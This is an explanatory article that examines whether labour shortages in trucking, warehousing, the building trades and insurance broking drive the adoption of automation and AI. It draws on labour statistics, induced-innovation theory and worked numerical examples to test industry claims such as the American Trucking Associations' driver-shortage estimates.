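# Labour shortages in trades, trucking, logistics and insurance broking as a driver of automation and AI adoption

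## The claim that labour shortages drive automation, and how it can be tested

Employers in road haulage, warehousing, the building trades and insurance have complained for years that they cannot find enough workers. Companies that make robots, driverless trucks and AI software now cite this shortage and offer their products as the solution. Automation, the use of a machine or program to do a task that a worker did before, usually raises fears that workers will lose out. According to the shortage argument, nobody is displaced because the machines fill jobs that nobody wanted. Economists, drivers' associations and the companies disagree about how much of this is true.

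### The claim as its holders put it

In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2026, Damion Shelton, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, presented labour shortages as a reason for automation. Agility makes Digit, a two-legged robot that carries plastic boxes around warehouses. Shelton (2026) described manual work as under pressure from an ageing workforce, high turnover and frequent injuries, and cited a government projection of more than a million vacancies a year in manual warehouse jobs. On this account, a robot in one of those jobs takes nothing from a human worker and lets the business grow and hire elsewhere. Two years earlier, Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, had said "Nobody wants these jobs" of some 1.1 million unfilled warehouse posts (Fortune, 2024).

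Makers of driverless trucks make a similar argument. *Autonomous Trucking* (Ezzy, 2026), a set of slides for California's transportation commission, lists a need for 1.2 million additional drivers over a decade and annual turnover above 90% at large fleets. It presents the system made by Aurora, Ezzy's employer, as a "stable driver supply". *Potential Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025), a one-page brief from another developer, Torc, adds that many drivers will reach retirement age within ten years. It cites a projection by the American Trucking Associations (ATA), which represents haulage firms, of a possible shortage of 160,000 drivers by 2030. Torc proposes that machines take the long hauls while people drive local routes and sleep at home. Both documents use old figures, with turnover data from 2019 or earlier and a shortage projection from 2021.

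The argument is also made in China. DIGITIMES's *UBTech CEO says robots will take over most physical jobs* (2026) describes worker shortages and rising costs in Chinese factories, and reports that the head of UBTech, which makes humanoid robots, expects the change within 20 years.

Shelton cited Amazon as evidence that robots do not displace people. The company had about 88,000 employees in 2012, when it bought the robot maker Kiva, and over the next 13 years it installed more than a million robots and hired a further 1.4 million people. But Amazon's sales grew enormously in those years, and the headcount alone does not show how many people it would have hired without the robots. The example is also odd evidence for a labour shortage, since Amazon evidently found 1.4 million people willing to take its jobs, a great many of them in warehouses.

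The claim bundles together four questions, and an answer to one of them settles little about the rest:

1. Is there a shortage of workers in these jobs, or something else that looks like one?
2. When workers do become scarce, do firms automate, or do they raise pay, train people or turn business away?
3. Can machines now do the work, in ordinary use and without a person standing by?
4. If scarce labour is what draws technology in, why has AI gone first to professional office work?

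A trade may have a real labour shortage before any machine can do its work. Machines may also work well in trades without a shortage, but there they compete with people who want the jobs, so automation can't be defended as only filling vacancies.

### Vacancies, tight markets and shortages

The official count of vacancies, or unfilled jobs, in the United States comes from a monthly survey of employers by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Under BLS's *Data Definitions*, a job is open on the last business day of the month if a specific position exists with work to be done, the job could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting outside candidates for it. The vacancy rate is unfilled jobs as a share of all jobs, filled and unfilled.

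Irwin (2026) reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that this rate was 4.6% in October 2026. It had been 4% in December 2025 and 7.5% at its peak in March 2022. Openings rose by 214,000 over the month. Finance and insurance, which the survey treats as one sector, added 162,000, and professional and business services added 108,000. Together they added more than the total, so openings fell overall in the rest of the economy, which includes trucking, warehousing and construction.

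A tight labour market is one with many vacancies for each job seeker. A labour shortage is a narrower condition in which employers want more workers at the going wage than are willing to work for it. It lasts until pay, conditions, supply or demand change. Economists have long been uneasy with the word, because in a textbook market the wage rises until the gap closes. Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958), in *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, asked in what sense a shortage could exist. One answer is that wages take time to rise.

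Suppose a region has 1,000 truck drivers earning $1,000 a week, and hauliers there want exactly 1,000. Each extra $10 a week draws in five more drivers and leads the hauliers to want five fewer. Then a large distribution centre opens, and the hauliers want 120 more drivers at any given wage.

| Stage | Weekly wage | Drivers willing to work | Drivers wanted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the centre opens | $1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
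| Demand has risen, pay has not | $1,000 | 1,000 | 1,120 | 120 |
| Pay has risen halfway | $1,060 | 1,030 | 1,090 | 60 |
| Pay has caught up | $1,120 | 1,060 | 1,060 | 0 |

While pay stays at $1,000, the hauliers have 120 unfilled driving jobs, a vacancy rate of nearly 11%, and they are right to report a shortage. Raising pay to $1,120 ends the shortage but brings in only 60 more drivers. At that wage, the hauliers no longer want to fill the other 60 jobs. Some of the freight goes by rail, some does not move, and a machine may do some of the work if one exists at the right price.

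The example also gives a reason for the lag. To attract 60 new drivers, the hauliers must also raise the pay of their 1,000 existing drivers by $120 a week. The weekly pay bill therefore goes up by $187,200, of which $120,000 goes to the existing drivers. An employer might well prefer to advertise more and hope to fill the jobs at the current wage.

*How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) points out that even a market in balance has some vacancies, and that no precise line divides a tight market from a shortage. BLS also publishes no vacancy count by occupation, so the last column of the table has no official counterpart for truck drivers or electricians. The paper instead looks for indirect signs, mainly pay rising faster than in jobs with similar requirements, in four occupations: home care workers, pharmacists, physical therapists and special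 education teachers. It found a shortage in none of them, though the study took place during a deep recession. The pharmacists' case resembles the example. Industry representatives described a shortage some years earlier, when grocery stores were adding pharmacies and opening hours were getting longer, and demand then fell back as wages rose.

### Turnover and the million vacancies

Turnover is the number of workers who leave in a year as a percentage of the number employed. BLS's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* defines the annual separations rate the same way, as the year's departures divided by average employment, times 100.

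High turnover produces vacancies even when there is no shortage. A fleet of 100 drivers with 90% turnover must hire 90 people a year to stay the same size. If each seat takes three weeks to fill, about five are empty on any given day. This would happen even in a region with a driver for every truck, because the 90 who left may have gone to nearby fleets. The economist Kristen Monaco described trucking in roughly these terms to Heavy Duty Trucking, saying that "in the aggregate, you have nearly enough drivers" but that they keep switching companies. Ezzy puts the need for 1.2 million extra drivers and the 90% turnover under a single heading, as if they were one problem, but a driver who moves between fleets adds to turnover without changing how many extra drivers are needed.

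The figure of a million warehouse vacancies has a similar flaw. It appears to come from BLS projections of "occupational openings". The current edition of BLS's *Hand Laborers and Material Movers* projects 904,200 openings a year for 2025–35 in a group that held 6.9 million jobs in 2025. BLS's *Occupational Separations Methodology Frequently Asked Questions* defines projected openings as positions "created and filled" over a year, whereas a vacancy is an unfilled job. It also warns that the projected number represents only demand. BLS does not project supply, so the figure cannot show a shortage.

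Most of the openings arise because people retire, leave the labour force or move to another occupation. BLS expects the group to gain 288,900 jobs over the decade, or about 29,000 a year, which is about 3% of the annual openings. In most occupations, according to BLS, departures create many more openings than growth does. The number therefore does not show that a million posts are standing empty, though a robot maker could fairly argue that a job which about one worker in eight gives up each year is not a good job.

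### Why a post stays empty

The simplest cause of a labour shortage is low pay. *The Churn* (2025), from OOIDA, an association of owner-operators and other drivers, argues that fierce competition between carriers squeezed labour costs and left drivers' wages flat or falling in real terms for decades. If that is right, the remedy is higher pay. Low pay may also be the cause in warehouse work. Median pay for hand labourers and material movers was $38,220 in May 2025, a quarter below the median for all occupations. These workers need no formal qualification and learn the job in a month or less, so slow training cannot explain a lasting shortage.

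Shortages can persist in occupations where training takes years. Barnow and colleagues give the example of physicians, whose numbers cannot rise quickly even when the need is clear. Electricians are a milder case. A pay rise may attract more apprentices this year, but it adds qualified electricians only when those apprentices finish training. The remedy is to open training places early. Automation is not obviously faster, since replacing labour with equipment can also take several years.

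If bad conditions cause a shortage, the job needs to change. Torc's brief lists irregular schedules, long hours, stress and poor food on the road. The makers' argument for automation is most persuasive here, because a machine that takes over the nights away from home removes what puts people off the job. Shippers could also improve conditions without automation by reducing the time drivers waste waiting for loads, which the same brief mentions.

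Churn is different because a firm may have chosen it. Burks, Kildegaard and colleagues (2023) model trucking firms for which high turnover is part of the cheapest way to run the business. Recruiting more newcomers would not reduce that turnover, and academic economists and the American Trucking Associations (ATA) have long disputed whether it amounts to a shortage.

Sometimes shortages arise because the supply of workers shrinks. Fong (2026), in *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?*, describes a new squeeze after US authorities cracked down on commercial licences held by foreign nationals and began to insist that drivers speak English. Fong's evidence is better than a projection: driver pay has risen, spot rates (the price per mile for a truck hired at short notice) are high, and carriers are turning down more loads, mainly because capacity has left the market. A change of policy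 would be the quickest remedy in this case.

Substituting machinery for labour is one of 16 ways that Barnow and colleagues say a firm might respond to a shortage of workers. Others include advertising more widely, using overtime, improving pay, contracting work out and refusing orders.

### Three kinds of technology

"Automation" and "AI" each cover many different products, though people on both sides of the debate talk about them as if they were one. Vehicles and robots do physical work, so they have to cope with weather, loose boxes and other people, and someone has to build, insure and repair each one. The goal in trucking is Level 4 driving, in which a truck can drive set routes under set conditions with no human on board, though it may need help from a remote assistant. Among robots, humanoids get most of the attention but so far do little of the work. Alexander (2026), in *Tesla and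 Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined*, judges that humanoids are still mostly used for demonstrations, and that the automation now changing company payrolls consists of wheeled machines, robot arms and software.

Office software handles documents, messages and calculations. A firm can add another copy in an afternoon, and mistakes usually lose money rather than endanger lives. Insurance broking, which statisticians usually count as part of finance, is a useful comparison with trucking and warehousing because it is office work whose employers also say they are short of people. If labour shortages and ease of automation both drive adoption, broking should be among the first industries to automate.

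Some tools help workers without replacing them. Lane-keeping and automatic braking make a truck easier to drive, but it still needs a driver. So does a truck with Level 3 automation, because a person must be ready to take the wheel. Heavy Duty Trucking quotes Monaco calling Level 4 the "tipping point" at which drivers might leave the cab. Assistive tools can still ease a shortage if they let each worker do more or make the job bearable enough to keep. But buying one does not fill a vacancy, so a count of "AI adoption" that includes these tools does not measure how much labour has been replaced.

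Even a Level 4 truck takes over only some of the tasks in a trucking job. Torc expects work for hub operators, remote assistants, technicians and inspectors, and concludes that automation will augment the trucking workforce rather than replace it. That may be true of the workforce as a whole, but the trucks are designed to run long routes without a driver in the cab.

### What each kind of evidence can show

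Economists can use theory to work out when more expensive labour should lead a firm to buy a machine and when it should make the firm shrink instead. Theory cannot show how large these effects are or whether a given trade meets the conditions for them.

Labour statistics are mainly useful for judging whether a shortage exists. Pay that rises faster than pay in similar jobs is a fair sign of scarcity, and flat pay is a reason to doubt an employer's complaint, except where a government or insurer sets the wage. However, the categories are coarse, and a single occupational code can cover people with quite different skills. If wages and robot orders rise together, the figures alone are not enough to establish which caused the other, or whether a boom caused both.

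Natural experiments provide the best available evidence on whether labour shortages cause automation. In a natural experiment, an event outside firms' control changes the labour supply for some firms but not others, and researchers compare the two groups. The licence crackdown that Fong describes might become one if it took many drivers from some carriers and few from others. Researchers could then check whether the carriers that lost many drivers ordered more driverless trucks. But each result depends on the period and the machines then on sale, so what farmers or factories did with one generation of equipment may be a poor guide to what an insurance broker does with a language model.

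The best evidence of whether machines can do the work is deployment records, such as miles, hours, boxes moved and whether a person was standing by. Most of these records come from the manufacturers, so they need careful reading. Agility told investors in 2026 that it had more than $300 million in "committed" orders, but GeekWire found in the small print that the sum depended on milestones and came from one undisclosed customer's three-year contract for 1,000 robots. Even a good deployment record doesn't show why the customer bought the machine.

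In surveys, managers can say directly why they automate, but their answers deserve some suspicion because those who are cutting the wage bill have an incentive to cite unfilled posts. Usage records are harder to embellish and can show which occupations have taken up AI, but not whether those occupations were short of workers. Investment data show what investors expect to be profitable. For example, investors valued Agility at $2.5 billion when the company was losing money and its initial filings for the deal did not disclose its revenue.

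## Theory: when scarce labour should bring in machines

The shortage argument is a version of what economists call induced innovation, the idea that people invent and adopt ways of using less labour when its price rises. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu 2010) traces the idea to John Hicks, who wrote in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in the relative prices of labour, capital and land "is itself a spur to invention". Hicks expected the inventions to save on whatever had become more expensive. Thirty years later, the historian H. J. Habakkuk used the idea to explain why the United States mechanised faster than Britain in the nineteenth century. American workers were scarce and expensive, so manufacturers there gained more by replacing them with machines.

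Robert Allen argued in 2008 that high British wages drove the Industrial Revolution. Machines such as the spinning jenny cut the labour needed to make cotton, and they spread quickly in Britain but slowly in France and India, where they saved less in wages. Mark Elvin wrote about a sophisticated spinning wheel for hemp that people in China used in the fourteenth century and later gave up, largely because labour was so cheap. These comparisons suggest that high wages encourage mechanisation, but Britain and India differed in many other ways.

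Scarce labour can also discourage firms from adopting machines, because fewer workers are available to use them and high wages leave less profit to spend on them. According to Acemoglu, this effect is the stronger one in most of the growth models economists use, so scarce labour slows technical progress in those models. His paper works out the conditions under which Hicks and Habakkuk are right.

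### Acemoglu's condition

Suppose output is F(L, θ), where L is the number of workers and θ (theta) measures how advanced the technology is. Land, buildings and other inputs are fixed. An inventor chooses θ and pays a development cost C(θ), which rises faster as θ increases. The best θ maximises F(L, θ) − C(θ), which means improving the technology until the last improvement adds only as much to output as it costs.

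Now take away some workers. The development cost has not changed, so the inventor goes further only if improvements have become more valuable. A line of calculus gives the answer:

dθ/dL = (∂²F/∂L∂θ) ÷ (C″ − ∂²F/∂θ²)

The denominator is positive under Acemoglu's assumptions, so the fraction has the same sign as its numerator. The numerator is the effect of better technology on the marginal product of labour, which is the output that one more worker adds.

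- If ∂²F/∂L∂θ < 0, better technology lowers the marginal product of labour. The technology is labour-saving, and scarcer labour encourages it.
- If ∂²F/∂L∂θ > 0, better technology raises the marginal product of labour. The technology is labour-complementary, and scarcer labour discourages it.

A driverless truck is a plausible example of labour-saving technology. Suppose a haulier has 100 loads a day and 100 drivers to carry them. A driverless truck would deliver nothing extra. But if ten drivers leave, each of the first ten driverless trucks moves a load that would otherwise have stayed in the yard, so the shortage of drivers makes the trucks more valuable.

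A shortage of drivers instead makes route-planning software a worse investment if the software lets each driver deliver 10% more. With 1,000 drivers, the software adds as much as 100 extra drivers would, but with 800 it adds only as much as 80, and it costs the same to write in both cases. The Cobb–Douglas production function, a formula used in much of the economics of growth, always gives this result. In its simplest form, output is H(θ)L^β, where θ is technology, L is labour and β is between 0 and 1, so better technology multiplies what every worker adds.

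A tool that helps workers can still be labour-saving. If a haulier has only 100 loads and software lets 100 drivers do the work of 110, an extra driver has nothing to carry. Acemoglu shows that technology which makes workers more productive can have this effect when a firm must use labour and equipment in nearly fixed proportions. But better equipment complements labour whenever doubling both workers and equipment would double output. So whether a vendor calls its product an assistant or a replacement does not determine how a shortage would affect demand for it.

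Acemoglu gives a worked example in which θ moves tasks from workers to machines:

F = 3[θK^(1/3) + (1 − θ)L^(1/3)]T^(2/3), with C(θ) = 3θ²/2

Here capital K and land T both equal 1, so the inventor's best choice is θ = 1 − L^(1/3). When L is 1/64, θ is 0.75 and the wage is 4. If the workforce falls to 1/125, about half its former size, θ rises to 0.8 and the wage rises to 5. If θ had stayed at 0.75, the wage would have reached 6.25. The remaining workers earn more than before, but the new machines eliminate more than half of the pay rise that scarcity would have given them, so machines that arrive during a shortage can still hold down wages.

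Scarce labour can also bring in machines without any technical progress. Suppose firms choose their machines in a competitive market and no firm's choice affects what others know. British factories would then have bought the same machines as American factories unless those machines lowered net output in Britain. The American factories would simply have been adapting to a shortage of workers. In Acemoglu's analysis, scarcity produces a real advance only if knowledge spreads from one firm to others or an inventor with market power sells the technology. In both cases, firms start out with less technology than would be best for the economy, so a push towards more of it can raise output.

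The effect of scarce labour on technology may differ between industries. In Acemoglu's model with many industries, a general shortage raises wages everywhere, and technology advances where it saves labour and declines where it complements labour. A national shortage might therefore speed up work on driverless trucks while slowing work on better hand tools for electricians.

Wages have risen over the long run as technology has improved, which is a reason to doubt that technology is often labour-saving in this sense. Acemoglu replies with a multi-period version of the model, in which a new machine lowers the value of an extra worker today, but the knowledge gained from building it raises output and wages later. He treats which kind of technology a given industry has as an empirical question, and expects the answer to vary with the period and the institutions.

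### Which tasks go to machines

So far technology has been a single number. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, instead divide production into tasks, some of which go to workers and others to machines. This is closer to how a warehouse manager would think about it. The rule in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Demographics and Automation* (2021) is that a firm automates a task if a machine exists that can do it and

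W/A > P_M

where W is the wage, P_M is the price of using the machine, and A is the worker's output relative to the machine's. The firm compares what it pays for the same amount of work.

In an invented example, a robot costs $18 an hour and moves 40 boxes in that time. A person moves 60, so A is 1.5. The robot becomes cheaper once the wage rises above $27 an hour. At a wage of $24, a person costs $16 for every 40 boxes and the firm has no reason to buy the robot, but at $30 the person costs $20 for the same work.

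Higher wages encourage automation only in tasks that a machine can do. If no machine can rewire an old house, that work won't be automated even if electricians' wages double. Factors other than wages affect which tasks machines can do. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), AI gets better at a task as data about it accumulate, so people who still do the task eventually help to train the AI that replaces them.

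When a firm automates a task, the people who did it must compete for the tasks that remain, which pushes wages down. This is called the displacement effect. But automation also makes production cheaper, so firms produce more and need more people for the remaining tasks. The size of this productivity effect depends on how much the machine saves. In the example, the robot saves $2 on every 40 boxes when the wage is $30, and nearly nothing when the wage is $27.01. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that when the saving is small enough, the displacement effect is larger and automation lowers the wage. A modest pay rise tends to bring in machines with such small savings, because they are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace.

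*Demographics and Automation* applies the model to ageing, which leaves industry short of the middle-aged and younger workers who do most manual production work. Their wage rises, firms adopt more of the machines already on sale, and developers produce new ones. The response is stronger in industries that rely more on these workers and in industries whose tasks are easier to automate. In an ageing country, this automation never pushes the wage below its starting level, because it is a response to a wage that has already risen. But in a country that imports the same machines without having had the shortage, robots can reduce both wages and employment. The claim that automation during a shortage harms nobody is therefore more convincing for the place with the shortage than for other places where the machines are sold.

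New tasks for workers can offset some of the displacement, which *Automation and New Tasks* calls the reinstatement effect. The work of Torc's hub operators and remote assistants would be an example of such tasks. Automation on its own always reduces labour's share of the value that firms produce, and it may reduce the demand for labour even as productivity rises.

Economists disagree about how these effects balance. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that labour's share of output in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries is above the level that would maximise wages. More automation should then raise wages while reducing labour's share. They attribute 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in that share. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), output per worker rises with automation in every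 case, but wages rise only if AI and labour are complements. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, simulate a 1% fall in the price of AI in a typical Latin American economy. Demand for formal workers falls if AI substitutes for them, and formal employment grows if AI complements them. A national average for that relationship is a poor guide to a particular trade, since the same haulier may buy both a driverless truck, which replaces a driver, and a route planner, which helps one.

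### The firm that buys a machine

Automation involves two decisions, made by different companies. A warehouse or haulier decides whether to buy a machine that is already on the market, while a developer decides whether to create one. People who cite shortages as a cause of automation usually treat these as a single decision.

The task model assumes that any firm can hire as many people as it wants at the going wage, so no post stays empty. In a real shortage, an employer also pays to recruit and loses business while posts are empty, and these costs matter when it decides whether to buy machines. There is some evidence that difficulty hiring affects automation separately from wages. Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler (2020), in *Labor Supply and Automation Innovation*, found fewer automation patents in German regions that received more immigrant workers, although earlier research had found that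 these immigrants did not affect wages.

In another example with invented numbers, a warehouse worker costs $900 a week, and the firm earns $500 a week above that cost while the post is filled. A machine that does the same work all year costs $56,000 a year, including maintenance and supervision. The firm should buy the machine if its annual cost is less than a full year's pay plus the cost of recruitment plus the margin lost while the post is empty.

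| Situation | Pay for a full year | Recruitment and training | Margin lost while empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers are easy to find: one hire a year, two weeks empty | $46,800 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $51,800 |
| Workers are scarce, pay unchanged: one hire a year, 12 weeks empty | $46,800 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $58,800 |
| Workers are scarce, firm pays 10% more: a hire every two years, two weeks empty each time | $51,480 | $3,000 | $410 | $54,890 |
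| Workers are scarce, every firm pays 10% more: one hire a year, 12 weeks empty | $51,480 | $6,000 | $4,920 | $62,400 |

If the firm leaves pay unchanged, the shortage is enough to make the machine worth buying. But a 10% pay rise is cheaper still, provided that it fills the post quickly and keeps people in the job. The main objection to the popular claim that shortages drive automation, as it applies to buyers, is that the machine has to cost less than both a pay rise and an empty post.

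The last row is the employers' best answer to that objection. If neighbouring warehouses match the pay rise and no new workers come forward, everyone pays more and the posts stay empty just as long. The machine is then clearly the better choice. The case for automation therefore depends partly on how far higher pay draws in new workers rather than moving existing ones between employers.

Even in a severe shortage, pay is by far the largest cost. In the second row, the post is empty for nearly a quarter of the year, but recruitment and lost margin together make up only a fifth of the total. A firm with well-paid staff and no vacancies could easily have a stronger reason to automate than this warehouse.

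Some firms will give up the work instead. Suppose the post earns $100 a week above the worker's pay, not $500. A full year's work is then worth $52,000 to the firm, and the machine costs $56,000. When workers are easy to find, the firm makes a profit of $1,000 a year on the post. When they are scarce, it loses money whether it hires at the old wage, pays more or buys the machine, so it closes the post and turns the business away. Some firms can also relocate. A company can put its next warehouse in a town with more workers, but an electrician has to wire a building where it stands.

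The shortage must also last. Suppose the machine costs $280,000 to buy and run for its full life of five years, which is the same $56,000 a year. If workers are scarce for two years and then easy to find for three, staffing the post costs $273,000, which is $7,000 less than the machine. Leaving aside interest and resale value, the two options cost the same if the shortage lasts three years. A freight boom may well end sooner. Ageing is slow and easy to forecast, which makes it a better reason to invest in equipment. Because an industrial robot lasts about 12 years, Acemoglu and Restrepo measure ageing up to 2025 when they study robots installed before 2015.

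### The firm that develops one

A developer pays for an invention once and can then sell it to every firm with the same kind of work. In *Demographics and Automation*, developers have more reason to invest when wages are higher. But Acemoglu and Restrepo simplify the algebra by assuming that development costs rise in proportion to the industry's revenue, which removes the disadvantage of a small market. Acemoglu's 2010 model is more realistic on this point because the inventor pays a one-off cost, whatever the number of customers. A company building a driverless truck, for example, has to do most of the engineering before it sells the first one.

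A developer with a fixed cost to recover looks at the whole wage bill its product could replace. In an invented example that ignores interest, two occupations have 200,000 posts each. The first pays $40,000 a year, and a tenth of its posts are empty. The second pays $120,000 and has no vacancies. With every post filled, their annual wage bills are $8 billion and $24 billion. In either occupation, a developer could spend $4 billion on a product that does a quarter of the work, equal to 50,000 posts. The product costs $30,000 a year to make and run for each post's worth of work. The developer can sell it for five years and charge up to what a worker would cost.

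| Market | Posts' worth of work | Yearly margin on each | Margin over five years | After development cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce occupation at $40,000 | 50,000 | $10,000 | $2.5 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| Only the empty posts in that occupation | 5,000 | $10,000 | $0.25 billion | −$3.75 billion |
| Scarce occupation after pay rises to $50,000 | 50,000 | $20,000 | $5 billion | +$1 billion |
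| The same, after employers cut a quarter of the posts | 37,500 | $20,000 | $3.75 billion | −$0.25 billion |
| Well-paid occupation with no vacancies | 50,000 | $90,000 | $22.5 billion | +$18.5 billion |

Vacancies make little difference to the developer's return. Even if employers would pay 50% more to cover an empty post, the margin in the scarce occupation would reach only $3 billion over five years, and the project would still lose money. A developer that sold its product only to fill empty posts would recover about a sixteenth of what it had spent. Companies that present their machines as a way to fill jobs nobody wants therefore also need customers to use the machines in posts that people now hold, unless vacancies are extremely common or development is cheap.

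Scarcity can still attract a developer if it raises pay across the occupation. A rise of $10,000 doubles the developer's margin on each post's worth of work, because the product costs no more to make, and the project becomes profitable. But higher pay also leads employers to cut posts, and in the fourth row they cut enough to turn the profit back into a loss. The objection that scarce labour shrinks the market for inventions therefore applies even to a machine that replaces workers, if employers cut enough posts.

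The incentive to automate therefore depends on what caused the shortage. When demand for haulage grows, as with the new distribution centre in the earlier example, pay and the amount of work rise, and a developer of driverless trucks gains from both. When a licence crackdown pushes drivers out of the market, pay rises but some of the freight disappears. In at least one historical case, a larger supply of labour went with more invention. Danzer and colleagues note that Doran and Yoon found this for low-skilled immigration to the United States in the early twentieth century.

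The well-paid occupation is attractive to a developer even though nobody there is complaining of a shortage. Rival developers would probably enter the market and drive the price down, but the developer could cut its price from $120,000 to $46,000 and still break even. The example also assumes that both products cost the same to make and run, which favours the scarce occupation if its product is a robot and the other is a program. If the program can do similar work in three other office occupations of the same size, the developer can spread the $4 billion over 800,000 posts.

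## Labour statistics on truck drivers: is there a shortage?

Managers in American trucking began reporting a driver shortage in the 1980s, soon after the federal government deregulated the industry. They still report one, and have estimated its size. No official statistics cover exactly the drivers they mean, but data on pay, employment and freight rates are enough to test many of the industry's claims.

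### The industry's forecasts

In 2005 ATA, the hauliers' association, published a forecast by the consultancy Global Insight, whose method Burks and colleagues describe. The analysts projected demand for drivers with their own model of the US economy. To project supply, they divided the labour force into demographic groups, such as white men of a certain age, and calculated what share of each group drove trucks. They then applied those shares to the expected size of each group in later years. The industry had traditionally recruited young white men from blue-collar backgrounds, and there were going to be fewer of them. The analysts projected that demand would exceed supply by 111,000 drivers by 2014.

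This method's weak point is its assumption that the share of each age group driving trucks stays fixed. If 2% of an age group of 10 million people drive trucks and the group shrinks to 9 million, the method forecasts a fall from 200,000 drivers to 180,000. But the 2% partly reflects what trucking paid when the analysts measured it. Higher pay could raise the share, and a rise to 2.2% would make up nearly all of the loss. Global Insight recognised this, forecasting the shortfall "in the absence of substantial market adjustments" and telling the industry that drivers' pay had to rise relative to pay in house building.

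ATA later published larger estimates. Its chief economist, Bob Costello, presented one as a "warning shot to the industry", according to FreightWaves' *ATA's Costello projects out the driver shortage, and it's a big number*. Cullen reported the 2018 estimate in *ATA: Truck Driver Shortage Threatens Supply Chain* (2019) and the 2021 estimate in *ATA: Truck Driver Shortage Hits Record High of 80,000* (2021).

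| Forecast made in | Shortage at the time | Shortage projected |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | not given here | 111,000 by 2014 |
| About 2018 | not given here | 175,000 by 2026 |
| 2019 | 60,800 (end of 2018) | 160,000 by 2028 |
| 2021 | just over 80,000 | 160,000 in under ten years |

In October 2022 Costello put the shortage at roughly 78,000 drivers. According to Air Freight News' *ATA: Driver shortage remains near record high* (2022), this figure is the gap between the number of drivers now in the market and the "optimal number" for the freight on offer. The optimal number depends on what drivers cost, but the definition doesn't specify a wage.

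ATA's latest estimate seems to be a shortage of 78,800 drivers in 2022, which is the figure that Matrack (2026), a seller of vehicle trackers, found on the association's page in July 2026. A newer figure of 82,000 for 2026 circulates on trucking blogs, but Matrack could not trace it to any ATA document. Costello had once projected a shortfall of 175,000 for 2026, but he had changed his emphasis by October 2025. Overdrive's *DOT's Duffy killed the 'driver shortage' narrative* (2025) reports that he told ATA's annual conference that month that the country had "a quality problem around drivers, much more so than an absolute number".

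There has been more time to check the forecast for 2014. Hauliers did complain of a shortage that year, and rising spot rates showed that demand for trucks had increased. Fleets then raised pay, and more people became drivers from groups that had previously supplied few. By 2016 the market was sluggish and turnover had fallen. Burks and colleagues also looked at the whole recovery from the 2008–09 recession, using figures for non-managerial staff in long-distance general freight, most of whom are probably drivers. These workers' real hourly pay rose 11% between September 2009 and February 2016, and their number grew 15.7% from its low point in April 2010. Some of that growth was a rebound from the recession, but an industry that could not find people would have struggled to add them at that rate.

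### Three tests

Burks and colleagues test for a shortage in three ways.

David Blank and George Stigler proposed the oldest test in 1957: pay relative to similar jobs. Barnow and colleagues mainly relied on it. For truckers, the usual comparison is with house building. Hourly earnings in the two industries were about the same until around 2000. House building has paid more since then, though the gap nearly closed for a short period in 2011–12. A long shortage of truckers should have raised their relative pay instead. The comparison is rough, because the trucking figures include mechanics, clerks and sales staff, and one of the two series also includes drivers from outside the truckload business.

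An earlier paper, *Is the U.S. Labor Market for Truck Drivers Broken?* (Burks and Monaco, 2018), gives the industry more support. It compared truck drivers with blue-collar workers in general between 2003 and 2017. Drivers' wages and employment held up well in comparison, and their unemployment rate was persistently lower, so Burks and Monaco call the market tight. The two papers' findings differ partly because they use different comparison groups and partly because they study different drivers. The earlier paper covers all truck drivers, including those with local routes and steady hours, while the later one tries to isolate long-distance work.

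Vacancies would be the most direct evidence of a shortage, but the nearest category BLS publishes combines transport with warehousing and utilities. Vacancies in that category rose from 274,000 in April 2020 to 705,000 in December 2021, then fell to 444,000 by June 2023. Burks and colleagues accept that the middle of that period was exceptional. It also shows how quickly supply can respond. Long-distance truckload firms employed 11.4% more people in August 2022 than in July 2020, while their prices rose by as much as 60% before dropping back. By mid-2023 the industry was complaining of too many trucks.

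The last test comes from Kenneth Arrow and William Capron, who explained in 1959 how a shortage could persist in a free market. If demand keeps growing and new workers take a long time to arrive, supply may never catch up. Physicians and electricians need years of training, but a full-time course for a tractor-trailer licence takes six or seven weeks, and tuition at a Minnesota community college was $6,000 in 2022. Demand has not kept growing either. Spot rates rose and fell in cycles from 2007 to 2018, and each rise drew in trucks and drivers until there were too many.

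These tests make a decades-long shortage implausible, although short ones are still possible. There is also direct evidence that higher pay brings new people into trucking and does not only move drivers between employers. Burks and Monaco followed individuals in a large government survey and found that better earnings in trucking drew people in from other occupations, while better earnings elsewhere drew drivers out. Burks and colleagues also cite Jonathan Phares and Andrew Balthrop, who found in 2022 that wages affected entry into truck driving more strongly than entry into other blue-collar jobs.

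### ATA's reply, and the drivers who stay

When Burks and Monaco published their findings in a BLS journal in 2019, Costello replied that they had tested the wrong market. He said ATA had repeatedly emphasised that the shortage was mostly in long-distance truckload, in which hauliers carry full trailers from one customer to another. These firms employ between 15% and 20% of the country's heavy-truck drivers, so a serious shortage there could easily go unnoticed in national averages.

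His objection is reasonable, and Burks and colleagues agree that the problem is in this segment. But placing the shortage there makes ATA's number harder to accept. The country had just under two million employed heavy-truck drivers in 2022, and the segment's share, a fifth, is about 400,000. If most of the 78,000 missing drivers belong in this segment, roughly one in six of its jobs was empty in 2022, when its employment was still growing.

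In long-distance truckload trucking, driver turnover is a better-documented problem than a shortage of drivers. ATA surveyed its members about turnover for many years, and a separate association surveyed private fleets, the trucks that retailers and manufacturers run to carry their own goods. Less-than-truckload carriers combine small shipments from many customers, and their line-haul drivers move the combined loads between the carriers' terminals.

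| Drivers | Average yearly turnover | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Large truckload firms (revenue of $30 million or more) | 92.7% | 1996–2023 |
| Small truckload firms | 77.6% | 1996–2023 |
| Less-than-truckload line-haul | 11.8% | 2000–2022 |
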